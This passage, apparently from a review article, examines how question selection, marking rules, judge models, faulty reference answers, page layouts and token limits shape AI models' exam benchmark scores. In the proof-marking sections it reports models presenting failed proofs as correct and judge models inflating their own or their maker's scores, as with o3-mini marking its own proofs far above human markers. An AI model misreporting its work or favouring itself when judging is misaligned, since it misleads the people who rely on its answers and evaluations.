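Question selection alone could explain much of the gap. A real exam paper usually includes easy questions so that weaker candidates can earn some marks. If a third of a paper were simple questions of the kind the reviewers removed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 95% of them right, its mark on the whole paper would be about 71% rather than 60%, before any credit for method. Even GPT-4, a much weaker model, scored above 60% on the EPFL course questions, which shows how much scores depend on the choice of university questions.

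The testing conditions may also have lowered some models' scores. Gao and colleagues limited reasoning models to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of thinking, although the final answer could be any length. GPT-5 models needed far more text to reach their best marks on South Korea's mathematics paper. Such a cap lowers scores more for models that think at length than for others, so it can change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

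Without student scores, nobody can say whether 60% is a good result. Some university problems are so hard that half marks would earn a high grade. Students also have several days and open books for homework but only a few minutes for quizzes, so a collection that mixes homework and quizzes with examination questions has no single standard for comparison. The failure analysis covers only Gemini 3 Flash, and other models may fail at different points.

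The biggest limitation for predicting examination results is that Gao and colleagues didn't compare their ranking with any leaderboard's, so we can't tell from the low scores whether the rankings agree.

Some of the scores suggest that the order did hold up. Whenever successive versions from the same line of models were tested on the text problems, the newer version did better. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5, and newer versions of GLM, Kimi and MiniMax also beat older ones. A general-purpose leaderboard that ranked newer versions higher would have put all of these in the right order. The 13 models tested on both sets of problems also ranked similarly on them, with 68 of the 75 untied pairs in the same order, even though most models scored much lower on the problems with figures.

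Those are mostly easy comparisons, and the order is less stable among models with similar scores. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly ahead of GPT-5.2 on text problems and seven points behind on problems with figures. Their overall scores differ by about one point, which is less than the standard error of either score.

### Easy questions, sixteen times over

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, shows how errors add up even when each problem is short. Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 families of four elementary questions, most of which involve a picture. Three of the four questions vary the wording, objects or layout of the first while keeping its logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, for 16 correct answers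 in a row.

This rule lowered the five best models from near-perfect single-attempt scores to an average of 85.8%. The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single attempts right and answered all 16 correctly in 92.4% of families. If its errors had been independent, it would have had a perfect result in only 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, of families. If it had failed some families every time and made no errors on the rest, that figure would have been 97.8%. The actual result is much closer to the second case, and is about what independent errors would produce with only three or four answers per family, so Astra's errors were concentrated in relatively few families.

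This is good evidence against using pⁿ with an average accuracy, since the formula predicted failures in 30% of families, about four times the actual 7.6%. It doesn't show that errors in the steps of a physics derivation cluster in the same way. Four versions of one question have much more in common than the steps of a derivation, and *Humanity's First Exam* has no long derivations.

Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with misread pictures, the main source of errors, than with text and symbols.

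The level again depends on how the questions were selected. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong in four attempts. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at these questions, below the five best models, so a score of 85.8% on 16 answers in a row doesn't mean that these models are less reliable than people.

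A candidate sits an examination once, so the expected mark on a paper of separate short questions depends on single-attempt accuracy. A model that gets 97% of such questions right will average 97%, however its errors are distributed. Consistency matters more to a student who uses the model for a whole term or a lecturer who wants to know whether this year's result would hold for next year's paper.

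Requiring every answer to be right also separates models that would look nearly equal under a more lenient score. When Kelly and colleagues counted any success over several attempts, 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each solved between 98.5% and 100% of families. When every answer had to be right, the same models ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

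## Answer format, reference answers and marking

Marking rules matter as much on an examination as they do in *Humanity's First Exam*. The same physics candidate will score differently on four-option multiple-choice questions than on questions that require written answers, and differently again if the examiner gives credit for working.

### Guessing, elimination and the options themselves

Suppose that a model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions on a multiple-choice test with m options, and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score is

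score = K + (1 − K) / m.

A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random will score on average 70% with four options and 64% with ten. Guessing narrows the gaps between models but doesn't change their order, because a model that knows more answers still scores higher. With four options, models that know 80% and 60% of the answers score 15 points apart rather than 20.

Ruling out wrong options can change how models rank on a multiple-choice test. If a model knows 60% of the answers and can rule out two of the four options on the remaining questions, it will score 80% on average by guessing between the other two. A model that can't rule out any options has to know about 73% of the answers to match it. On a paper with written answers, the second model would be about 13 points ahead.

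A model can sometimes pick the right answer from the options alone. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to choose the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give 10%. By the formula above, these scores are equivalent to knowing 19% of the answers on MMLU and 34% on MMLU-Pro. The extra options in MMLU-Pro make guessing harder, but a language model wrote them, and they seem to make the right answer easier to spot. Accuracy without the question was 61% on YourBench's fully machine-written copy of MMLU.

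These figures measure how much the options reveal about the answer, not how much of a published score depends on those clues. Without the special training, the same small model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that also sees the question may ignore the clues.

Chandak and colleagues also tested 17 models with the options removed. The models wrote their own answers, and another language model checked whether these matched the reference answers. They used only questions that two people considered answerable without the options, 126 from GPQA Diamond and 493 from MMLU-Pro. On GPQA Diamond, scores fell by over 20% and the best models got 60%. Gemma-3 27B and a version of Llama trained on another model's outputs dropped well down the MMLU-Pro ranking, while small commercial chat models such as GPT-4o mini rose. Today's top models get nearly everything right on GPQA Diamond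 and may lose fewer marks when the options are removed.

Format made a similar difference on the Greek school entrance papers, where a small adapted model lagged well behind a larger one on closed questions but not on open-ended ones. Shortcuts such as elimination matter less for prediction when the examination is also multiple choice, as most of the CSAT is, because they earn marks there too.

### Final answers and full proofs

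Competitions such as the AIME require only a number as the answer to each problem, and by early 2025 leading models did about as well on them as the top human contestants. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models could also write proofs. They gave 11 models four attempts at each of the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for which students qualify through contests like the AIME. Four people with national olympiad experience marked the proofs, two to a problem, out of seven points, with partial credit for real progress.

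The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 25%. Seven models scored below 5%, and their 168 attempts included only one perfect solution.

The models' algebra was mostly sound. Their more common errors were flawed logic and skipping a crucial step as trivial. One model, QwQ, worked out that every even number satisfied the conditions of a problem but gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single final answer. The models almost always presented their solutions as correct, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem.

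Good results on final-answer competitions therefore did not predict how low the proof marks would be. The seven weakest models also could not be ranked by their proof marks, which were all too close to zero.

Later models closed the gap in little more than a year. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO by May. The first perfect scores at the International Olympiad followed in July 2026. The exam papers were different, but a rise from 30% to 98% is far too large to attribute to easier problems.

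Marking the newer proofs still took a lot of human work. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that some of its first mark schemes were too rigid to allow small variations on valid approaches, and that most were substantially revised. Three models then marked each proof, and people reviewed every solution.

### BLUEX v2 and marks for each criterion

Most written examinations require answers somewhere between a single number and an olympiad proof. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) contains 395 questions, with 919 sub-questions, from the 2022 to 2025 written entrance papers of two leading Brazilian universities, UNICAMP and USP. It excludes essays. Removing 39 sub-questions whose official answers contained images left 880 for each of 21 models. Text captions replaced the pictures in the questions, and each model saw its own answers to earlier parts of a question when it attempted a later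 part.

The universities publish expected answers but no detailed mark scheme. Santos and colleagues therefore used Sabiá-4, a Brazilian language model, to break each expected answer into criteria and then to judge whether a response met each one. Every criterion counts equally, so a response that meets m of k criteria scores 10 × m/k.

One example asks about the role of ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, in muscle contraction. The expected answer is that ATP supplies the energy to separate the cross-bridges between two proteins, actin and myosin. The three criteria are that the response describes ATP as the energy source, mentions the separation of the cross-bridges, and names both proteins. A response that omits only the separation meets two criteria and scores 6.67 out of 10, while a benchmark that accepted only the complete answer would give it zero.

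The weight given to each criterion can also change the mark. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira, 2025) uses the official mark tables of the Brazilian bar examination. One part of a criminal law question is worth 0.65 points: 0.20 for the principle that punishment can't pass to another person, 0.35 for the conclusion that a convict's death ends liability, and 0.10 for citing the law. A candidate who omits only the citation gets 0.55, or 85% of the marks. If the three criteria had equal weight, the same answer would get 67%.

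The table shows some of the BLUEX v2 results.

| Model | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 9.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.90 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 8.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview | 8.83 |
| Sabiá-4 | 8.60 |
| Phi-4 | 7.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.35 |
| Llama-3.2-11B Vision | 4.18 |

Models averaged 7.29 in mathematics and 8.52 in philosophy. Santos and colleagues suggest that one slip in algebra can ruin a whole answer, while a partly correct argument can still meet most of the criteria. If so, some of the difference in scores comes from how the answers were marked. An examiner who gave credit for a correct method after an early slip would probably give the models higher marks in mathematics.

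To check the judge, two people independently applied the same criteria to five models' answers to 11 sub-questions, which gave 200 verdicts each. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance would produce.

| Pair of markers | Verdicts in agreement | Kappa |
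|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 94.5% | 0.82 |
| Sabiá-4 and the first reviewer | 89.5% | 0.69 |
| Sabiá-4 and the second reviewer | 87.0% | 0.64 |

The two people disagreed with each other on 11 verdicts. The judge disagreed with one of them on 21 and with the other on 26. The judge was usually too lenient, accepting criteria that the people considered unmet.

That is accurate enough to separate a score of 9 from a score of 4. But the top five models are within 0.27 points of each other, and a sample of 11 sub-questions can't show whether the judge was equally lenient to all of them. Sabiá-4 wrote the criteria, marked the answers and also took the test, so its own score of 8.60 deserves particular caution. Santos and colleagues found no sign of favouritism among the five models they checked. Even so, an official examiner would not necessarily have given a mark of 9.10.

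### Automatic marking of students' work

Human examiners also disagree with each other, so a judge model's agreement with them means little unless it is compared with how well they agree among themselves. In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) had two qualified examiners independently mark each of 32,534 student answers to mock GCSE papers. GCSEs are the national examinations that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. The answers covered 328 questions in five subjects, and some were handwritten. Models then marked the same answers using the question and mark scheme, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

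The study used quadratic weighted kappa, which is for marks on a scale and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size.

| Subject | Best model | Model with each examiner (average) | The two examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| English language | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

A model can agree with two examiners more closely than they agree with each other by marking more consistently than either. If the examiners' errors are independent and kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, a marker who always gave the true mark would agree with each English examiner at about √0.65, or 0.81. The best model's agreement of 0.75 is higher than the 0.65 between the examiners but lower than a perfect marker's 0.81.

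This is strong evidence for short answers with a clear mark scheme but weaker evidence for essays, because the English results come from only eight questions. The authors work at Medly AI, which supplied the mock papers, and they picked the best model in each subject after seeing the results.

Agreement between people also depends on how finely they mark. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026), independent markers agreed exactly on only 19.6% of criteria. The study measured marks in steps of 0.05, so even a trivial difference counted as disagreement.

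*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with two human markers on a computer vision examination taken by 570 students. The two markers' totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The best LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the average of their totals by 1.64 points.

The comparison slightly favours the model because averaging two markers' scores cancels some of their errors. If human errors are independent and normally distributed, a third human marker would differ from that average by about 2.26 points. The model differed from it by less, and also did better than a human marker when the researchers made a fairer comparison.

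A small change to the instructions made most of the open models much less accurate. The researchers replaced a line asking for a strict but fair assistant with three sentences asking for a harsh one, including "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." With the new instructions, 14 of 17 open models were wrong by at least eight points on average. Three practically stopped marking, and two of those gave every student zero or nearly zero. Changing the word "harsh" made little difference. The errors came from the sentences about withholding credit, which contradicted a mark scheme full of partial credit. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, the model's written explanation listed marks the student had earned for 20% and 43% of the scripts it scored zero.

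The same instruction made ten open models worse and seven better at marking a machine learning examination with 1,038 students. Most of the models had been too generous on that examination, so harsher marking corrected some of their error. Large commercial models were less affected. GPT-5.5's average error on the computer vision examination rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points, which is larger than the human difference but far from a collapse in accuracy.

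A judge can also put students in roughly the right order while giving them the wrong marks. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compared three judge models with a university teacher on 3,041 answers to computer science questions. All three models' marks correlated with the teacher's at about 0.8, but on average DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 0.55 points too low out of 10 and Qwen-flash marked 1.28 points too high. If the teacher's marks for a class averaged 6, DeepSeek-V3.2's would average about 5.5 and Qwen-flash's about 7.3.

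When a single judge marks every model on a benchmark, a constant bias shifts all the scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. A benchmark with a lenient judge may therefore predict the order of models on an examination while overestimating all their marks. The ranking is distorted only if the judge is more lenient to some models than to others.

### Automatic marking of models' work

Accurate marking of students' scripts doesn't guarantee accurate marking of models' scripts, because people and models write differently and make different mistakes. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in marking accuracy using 224 solutions by students and 224 by language models to the same 14 high school mathematics problems. The models were told to write like students, and experts marked both sets by the same procedure. The table shows how often each judge was wrong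 by at least two marks.

| Judge | Students' solutions | Models' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

Every judge marked the models' solutions more accurately than the students', though for DeepSeek the difference was small. Gemini gave the same mark as the expert to 67.6% of the models' solutions but only 37.7% of the students'. When a second person marked 50 of the students' solutions, the two human marks matched 82% of the time and never differed by two or more, so the mark scheme was clear enough for people to apply consistently.

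These results seem to conflict with the GCSE study, where models marked mathematics about as well as examiners. Newer judges and different questions may each explain part of the difference. One GCSE example, worth two marks, is to find the highest common factor of 84 and 126. The *RealMath-Eval* problems include derivatives and conic sections, and their solutions have more steps where a marker can go wrong. In many of its worst errors, Gemini gave partial credit after a calculation error where the experts gave none.

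To predict how a model will do on an examination, a benchmark needs a judge that marks models' work accurately. *RealMath-Eval* suggests that this is easier than marking students' work, at least on school problems. But judges can be far too generous when they mark olympiad proofs. Petrov and colleagues gave three judge models a mark scheme and a verified solution and asked them to mark the 2025 USAMO proofs. One judge, o3-mini, gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 out of 42, while the human markers gave them 0.9.

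The marks o3-mini gave were also almost useless for ranking the models. It placed DeepSeek-R1's May version ninth of 11, although the human markers had placed it first. It placed QwQ first with 23.8 points, although the human markers had given it only 1.2. Excluding pairs of models that tied in either set of marks, o3-mini and the human markers ranked 24 pairs in the same order and 28 in opposite orders. Another judge, o4-mini, was much closer to the human marks but gave OpenAI's models 41.3% more points than would be expected from how it marked other companies' models.

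These judges are now old, but marking is still hard. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct USAMO solutions to make 48 flawed ones, then compared 20 models with expert markers. The quadratic weighted kappa between two experts was 0.76, higher than any model achieved. Even the experts gave the same mark to only 58% of the solutions, although 85% of their marks were within one point.

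Comparing a short answer with a reference answer is much easier. On questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, Chandak and colleagues found that a judge model with only 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based check when it had the reference answer. The far larger DeepSeek v3 did much worse without the reference answer. *Classroom Final Exam* also checked answers against references. But this method can't award marks for working, and it depends completely on the reference answers being right.

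### Errors in the reference answers

Suppose that a fraction e of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong. Let p be a model's accuracy on the other questions, and q the chance that it gives the same wrong answer as the reference. Its score is then

score = (1 − e)p + eq.

If 10% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 90%. Wrong references can also change how models rank. A model that gets 98% of the questions with correct references right and matches 5% of the wrong references scores 88.7%. A weaker model that gets 95% of the questions with correct references right but matches 40% of the wrong ones, perhaps because it makes the same common mistakes as the people who wrote them, scores 89.5%.

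Such errors matter most when models score near the maximum, as they now do on MMLU. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites several efforts to repair benchmarks, including MMLU-Redux, a cleaner version of MMLU with questions re-annotated by other researchers. It also cites an audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were probably wrong.

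Their own audit covered six physics benchmarks, including 202 text-only physics questions from HLE. GPT-5.6-Sol failed 98 of these on every attempt in the runs used for the audit. Physicists reviewed the 98 and found that 86 had a wrong reference answer, an ambiguity or some other fault. The benchmark's judge had rejected correct answers to four of the other 12, so only eight failures were the model's errors.

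If 86 of 202 questions are faulty, a model that solves every sound question will score only about 57%, plus any points it gains by matching faulty reference answers. If faults are about as common in the other subjects, the top score of 55.5% on all of HLE may have been close to the real maximum.

The table shows scores on three of the benchmarks before and after the physicists' corrections.

| Model | HLE physics | CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter) | PHYBench (school to olympiad physics) |
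|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 47.3 → 78.7 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 26.5 → 90.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.0 → 72.8 | 61.5 → 84.2 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.0 → 64.9 | 50.5 → 78.1 | 46.5 → 89.9 |

HLE scores increased after the researchers removed faulty questions, but they had audited only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. If it also scored zero on the removed questions in the main test, removing them would by itself raise its score from 47.3% to about 82%. This selection also favours GPT-5.6-Sol over the other models, which may have failed different questions.

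CMT-Benchmark is better evidence, because the physicists reviewed all 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped only one. Kimi K3 led before the repairs and came third afterwards, but it trailed GPT-5.6-Sol by three points, which is one or two questions out of 49.

PHYBench's automatic marker compared the form of two expressions, so it could reject an answer that was mathematically identical to the reference. In one problem, a rope holds three balls of weight P together while a fourth rests on top. GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension as P/(3√6), and the marker gave it zero because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal. With better marking and fewer faulty questions, GPT-5.6-Sol went from last of three models to first, but all three finished within three points of each other, so the new order is hardly more meaningful than the old one.

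Even problems from leading specialists can have wrong answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems that physicists contributed from current research, most of which would take a world expert up to a day. The organisers rewrote symbolic answers as numbers that a model couldn't guess, so that they wouldn't need a judge model. With web search and code execution, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50.

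Astra's first score was lower because the organisers had marked several more of its answers wrong. They then went back to the experts and found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. Once the experts had corrected these mistakes, all of those answers were right. The one remaining failure was on a problem that asked for the equation of a given curve, and the solution involved a play on the wording of the question.

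Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 46, and the three other models scored between 21 and 34. All four solved only problems that Astra also solved, so with the original solutions Astra would have lost at least as many marks as any of them, and its three-problem lead over Opus could have shrunk or disappeared.

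## Page images, time limits and other examination conditions

Even with sound marking, a model's score on an exam question may not be comparable with a student's, because the two usually see different versions of the question. One science page in Japan's national school test has a weather map, an instrument reading and a conversation in speech balloons. The conversation is about why the map gives an air pressure of 1,016 hectopascals when the instrument shows 916. The readings differ because the weather station is well above sea level. A student has to work out the order of the panels and connect the conversation to the map.

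Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, retyped the test pages by hand as plain text in reading order, with the figures in separate files. Their 44 questions come from the 2022 test, which about 929,000 pupils took. On the ten science questions with written answers, human markers gave GPT-5 75%, compared with a national average of 57.7%, but the pupils had to make sense of the original page layout before answering.

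Most benchmark builders extract the text, crop the figures or replace them with captions (as in BLUEX v2), and send each question separately, usually with no time limit. The model doesn't have to find each question, pick out the right figure or divide its time between questions.

### LiveK12Bench

*LiveK12Bench* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,114 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology from 200 Chinese high school papers published in 2026, too recent for most models to have trained on. About 70% of the questions are multiple choice. Twelve models answered them in the standard form, as text with cropped figures. For a harder subset, 11 of the models instead received images of whole pages and had to find each question by its number.

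The benchmark also has its own examination score, which gives half the weight to the answer and half to the working. Suppose a question is worth V marks, and the model earns O of them for the parts it answers correctly. A panel of judge models then checks the working for three kinds of error: misreading a condition, assuming something the question doesn't support, and making a faulty deduction. Each kind they find costs τ marks, so the mark for working is

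P = V − τ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃),

where each x is 1 if that kind of error is present and 0 if not. The score for the question is

S = w × P × (O / V) + (1 − w) × O,

with τ = 3 and w = 0.5. The examination score is the sum of S over all questions, divided by the sum of V and multiplied by 100.

A model that answers a 12-mark question correctly with one kind of error in its working gets 10.5 marks, or 88%. The same error on a five-mark question leaves 3.5 marks, or 70%. The published formula has no lower limit, so a correct answer to a three-mark question with all three kinds of error would score −1.5.

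Teachers do deduct marks for poor working, as the markers in Guangdong did. But they also give marks for sound working that leads to a wrong answer, and the formula has no credit for this. If a question has only one part and the answer is wrong, O is zero, so the score is zero however good the working is.

In mathematics, seven of the 12 models had a higher examination score than plain accuracy, probably because partial credit on multi-part questions and the extra weight of long questions outweighed the penalties. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had an examination score of 90.0 and an accuracy of 87.2%. In biology, the same model had an examination score of 74.1 and an accuracy of 88.0%. The fixed penalty may explain some of the difference between the two subjects, since it lowers scores most in subjects with many low-value questions.

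In the abstract, GPT-5's score drops from 79 to 53 when process and efficiency also count. The drop is smaller in the main results, where its average across the four subjects falls from 71.1% accuracy to an examination score of 64.0.

The new score hardly changes the order of the 12 models. The same two averages put 64 of the 66 pairs of models in the same order, so process marking was not needed just to rank them.

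### Right answers with flawed working

Wang, Yin and colleagues looked for lucky guesses by selecting about 200 questions that a model could plausibly answer correctly through poor reasoning. GPT-5 scored 83.0 for its answers and 56.0 for its working, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.9 and 76.9. GPT-5 misread conditions more than three times as often as Gemini 3 Pro.

These gaps depend partly on the scoring method. The difference between the two scores is proportional to the penalty, τ, so a penalty of one mark would shrink GPT-5's gap from 27 points to nine. An error in the working also doesn't prove that the model guessed, since the error may not have affected the answer. The totals are hard to reproduce as well. With equal weights, GPT-5's examination score on this set should be 69.5, the average of 83.0 and 56.0, but the published figure is 61.0.

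It's still reasonable to conclude that these models reason correctly less often than they answer correctly. This matters more to a student who wants to learn from the working than to one who only wants the correct option.

### How much do page images cost?

For questions with complicated layouts, such as those that run over two pages or sit far from their figures, accuracy on page images was 26 to 38 points below the "standard" accuracy in the same table.

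However, the standard figures for all 12 models are identical to their accuracies in mathematics on the main collection. The layout set has 50 questions from each of the four subjects, and most models did worse in physics and chemistry than in mathematics. The published drop therefore seems to compare text versions of all the mathematics questions with images of harder questions from four subjects.

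For a fairer comparison, the table below adds the model's average accuracy over the four subjects and its accuracy on a separate set of questions that tend to need long reasoning. The second figure gives some idea of how much the choice of hard questions can lower a score even when no page images are used.

| Model | Published "standard" accuracy | Average of four subjects | Long-reasoning set | Layout set, page images |
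|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.3 | 86.2 | 74.5 | 60.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.0 | 82.6 | 71.9 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 82.7 | 79.8 | 67.0 | 55.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.2 | 82.8 | 71.4 | 55.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.9 | 80.1 | 73.0 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5 | 82.7 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 38.0 |

(For GPT-5 on page images, the main results give 50.4% and the appendix 38%. Scores on 200 questions should be multiples of half a point, so the appendix figure is more plausible.)

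If the layout questions were as hard as the long-reasoning ones, page images would account for about half of the 32 points Claude Opus 4.6 lost and half of the 28 Gemini 3 Pro lost. This is only a rough estimate. A proper test would give the models the same 200 questions with and without page images.

In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested models on existing benchmarks with the questions presented as typed text and as images of that text. GPT-5.2's score fell from 92.3% with text to 90.9% with images on MMLU, and from 81.3% to 80.1% on GPQA. Some smaller models lost far more. Qwen3-VL-8B dropped from 93.6% to 30.7% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, mainly because it wrote much shorter answers and skipped the calculations. When it first copied out the text from the image and then solved the problem from its own copy, it scored 94.8%.

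So a strong model loses very little by reading clean print from an image. If page images really lower the leading models' scores by about 15 points in *LiveK12Bench*, the figures and layout must cause most of the drop. One physics question in the benchmark has a graph of x/t against t, where x is a car's displacement. GPT-5 correctly used the graph to find the acceleration, but then treated the graph as velocity against time and chose the wrong option.

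The 11 models ranked in a fairly similar order on page images and on the four-subject average, with 44 of the 54 untied pairs coming out the same way. But some models with similar scores changed order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-VL-32B both scored about 80% on the standard questions but were ten points apart on page images. That gap is about two standard errors for a set of this size, so it may not be just chance.

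### Whole papers and photographs

A student may upload a whole exam paper rather than one page. Yu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *TestHallVQA* with 10,242 questions from 382 science and mathematics papers. They identified each question only by its number, as in "Please answer question 3(b)ii", and added other pages from the same paper as distractions.

GPT-5 scored 85.8% when given only the relevant pages, 80.4% with up to ten pages and 65.6% with up to 40. The last figure covers only questions from the longest papers, which may be harder, so the extra pages don't necessarily explain the whole fall. Yu and Zhang also published a robustness score that compares the same questions with and without extra pages. That score implies that GPT-5 lost roughly four to six points when the number of pages rose to about ten.

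Photographed pages are also harder for models to read. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) compares 58 models on transcribing 1,475 pages, each in a clean version, a digitally degraded version and a real-world capture. Scores averaged 11.6 points lower on the real-world captures than on the clean pages, and a different model came first in each condition. A ranking based on clean files may therefore not hold for a student who photographs a worksheet.

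All 12 models in *LiveK12Bench* date from February 2026 or earlier, and its published code, QQ-MM's *LiveK12Bench*, lists no newer ones. The closest recent evidence is the chatbot trial on November's CSAT, where the free version of Perplexity lost marks because of figures in the PDF files but Claude Opus 5.5 did not. The best current models probably lose much less to page layout than GPT-5 did, though *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that they still misread some pictures.

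### Tokens in place of minutes

To imitate a time limit, Wang, Yin and colleagues capped the number of tokens a model could generate, including its hidden reasoning. They argue that tokens are a better measure than seconds because token counts don't depend on hardware speed. Models split text into tokens differently, but token counts for identical prompts varied by less than 9%, while the lengths of the models' answers varied about fivefold.

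On the long-reasoning questions, most models' accuracy fell by roughly half when the token limit was cut to 10% of the default, or about 3,200 tokens. In one case GPT-5 solved the first part of a geometry problem but ran out of tokens in the second, a line or two before the answer.

Even a mild limit changed the models' ranking. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 77.0% on the full budget but seventh with 63.8% on half the budget, while Kimi K2.5 lost only half a point.

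The instructions given to the models don't mention a limit, so this mostly measures how much they write by default. A student who knows that ten minutes are left will stop checking and write down an answer, but a model can't do the same if it isn't told that it is about to be cut off.

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did tell models about the limit. They gave seven models sets of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems, with the marks each problem was worth and one token budget for the whole set. The models could work in any order and skip any problem.

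The models mostly worked through the questions in order. In the 20-question sets, the amount of reasoning a question received had a correlation of −0.48 with its position and only 0.11 with the marks it was worth. DeepSeek V4 Pro did substantial work on 29% of the questions and didn't reach 61% of them. Telling the models to plan ahead spread their effort more evenly but didn't direct it to the questions worth the most marks.

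Separate prompts hide this weakness because each question has its own budget, and they may also hide some loss of accuracy. In *REST* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model answered 98.2% of pre-calculus questions correctly when given one at a time and 90.7% when given nine per prompt. In pre-algebra its accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 92.5%, so the loss depends on the topic.

### The programming interface and the chat window

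Researchers usually test models through an API, which lets a program send prompts to a model. Students mostly use a chat window, where the provider adds hidden instructions and may choose different settings. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They repeated each prompt five times, in a fresh chat each time. They switched off personalisation and tools, except that in Gemini they could only ask the model not to search the web.

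All seven systems scored lower in the chat window, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.52 across nine benchmarks and ranged from 0.07 to 0.96.

The low correlations are less of a concern than they appear. The 0.07 is for GSM8K, where all seven systems scored between 97.9% and 99.1% through the API, a spread of about three of the test's 237 questions. On AA-Omniscience, a test of specialist knowledge, API scores ranged from 14% to 63% and the correlation was 0.96. Range restriction and noise would produce this pattern even if the chat window affected every system equally.

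The effect was uneven, though. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, GPT-5.4 Thinking's score fell from 94% to 75% in chat, the lowest chat score of the seven. Wang, Baumann and colleagues tried publicly circulated versions of the hidden instructions and a range of settings, but none reliably closed the gap. The providers may also have run slightly different models in the two places, which outsiders can't check.

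A loss of three or four points on an examination matters mainly near a grade boundary. In practice, scores could also rise, because students would normally leave web search and code execution on.

### Which conditions to copy

The right test conditions depend on what someone wants to predict. A test of whether a student could get a good mark by photographing a take-home paper should use photographs, the chat window and every tool the student has. A test of how a model compares with candidates in an exam hall should give the model only the tools the candidates are allowed. Running code, as Claude did on the CSAT, is acceptable only in the first kind of test.

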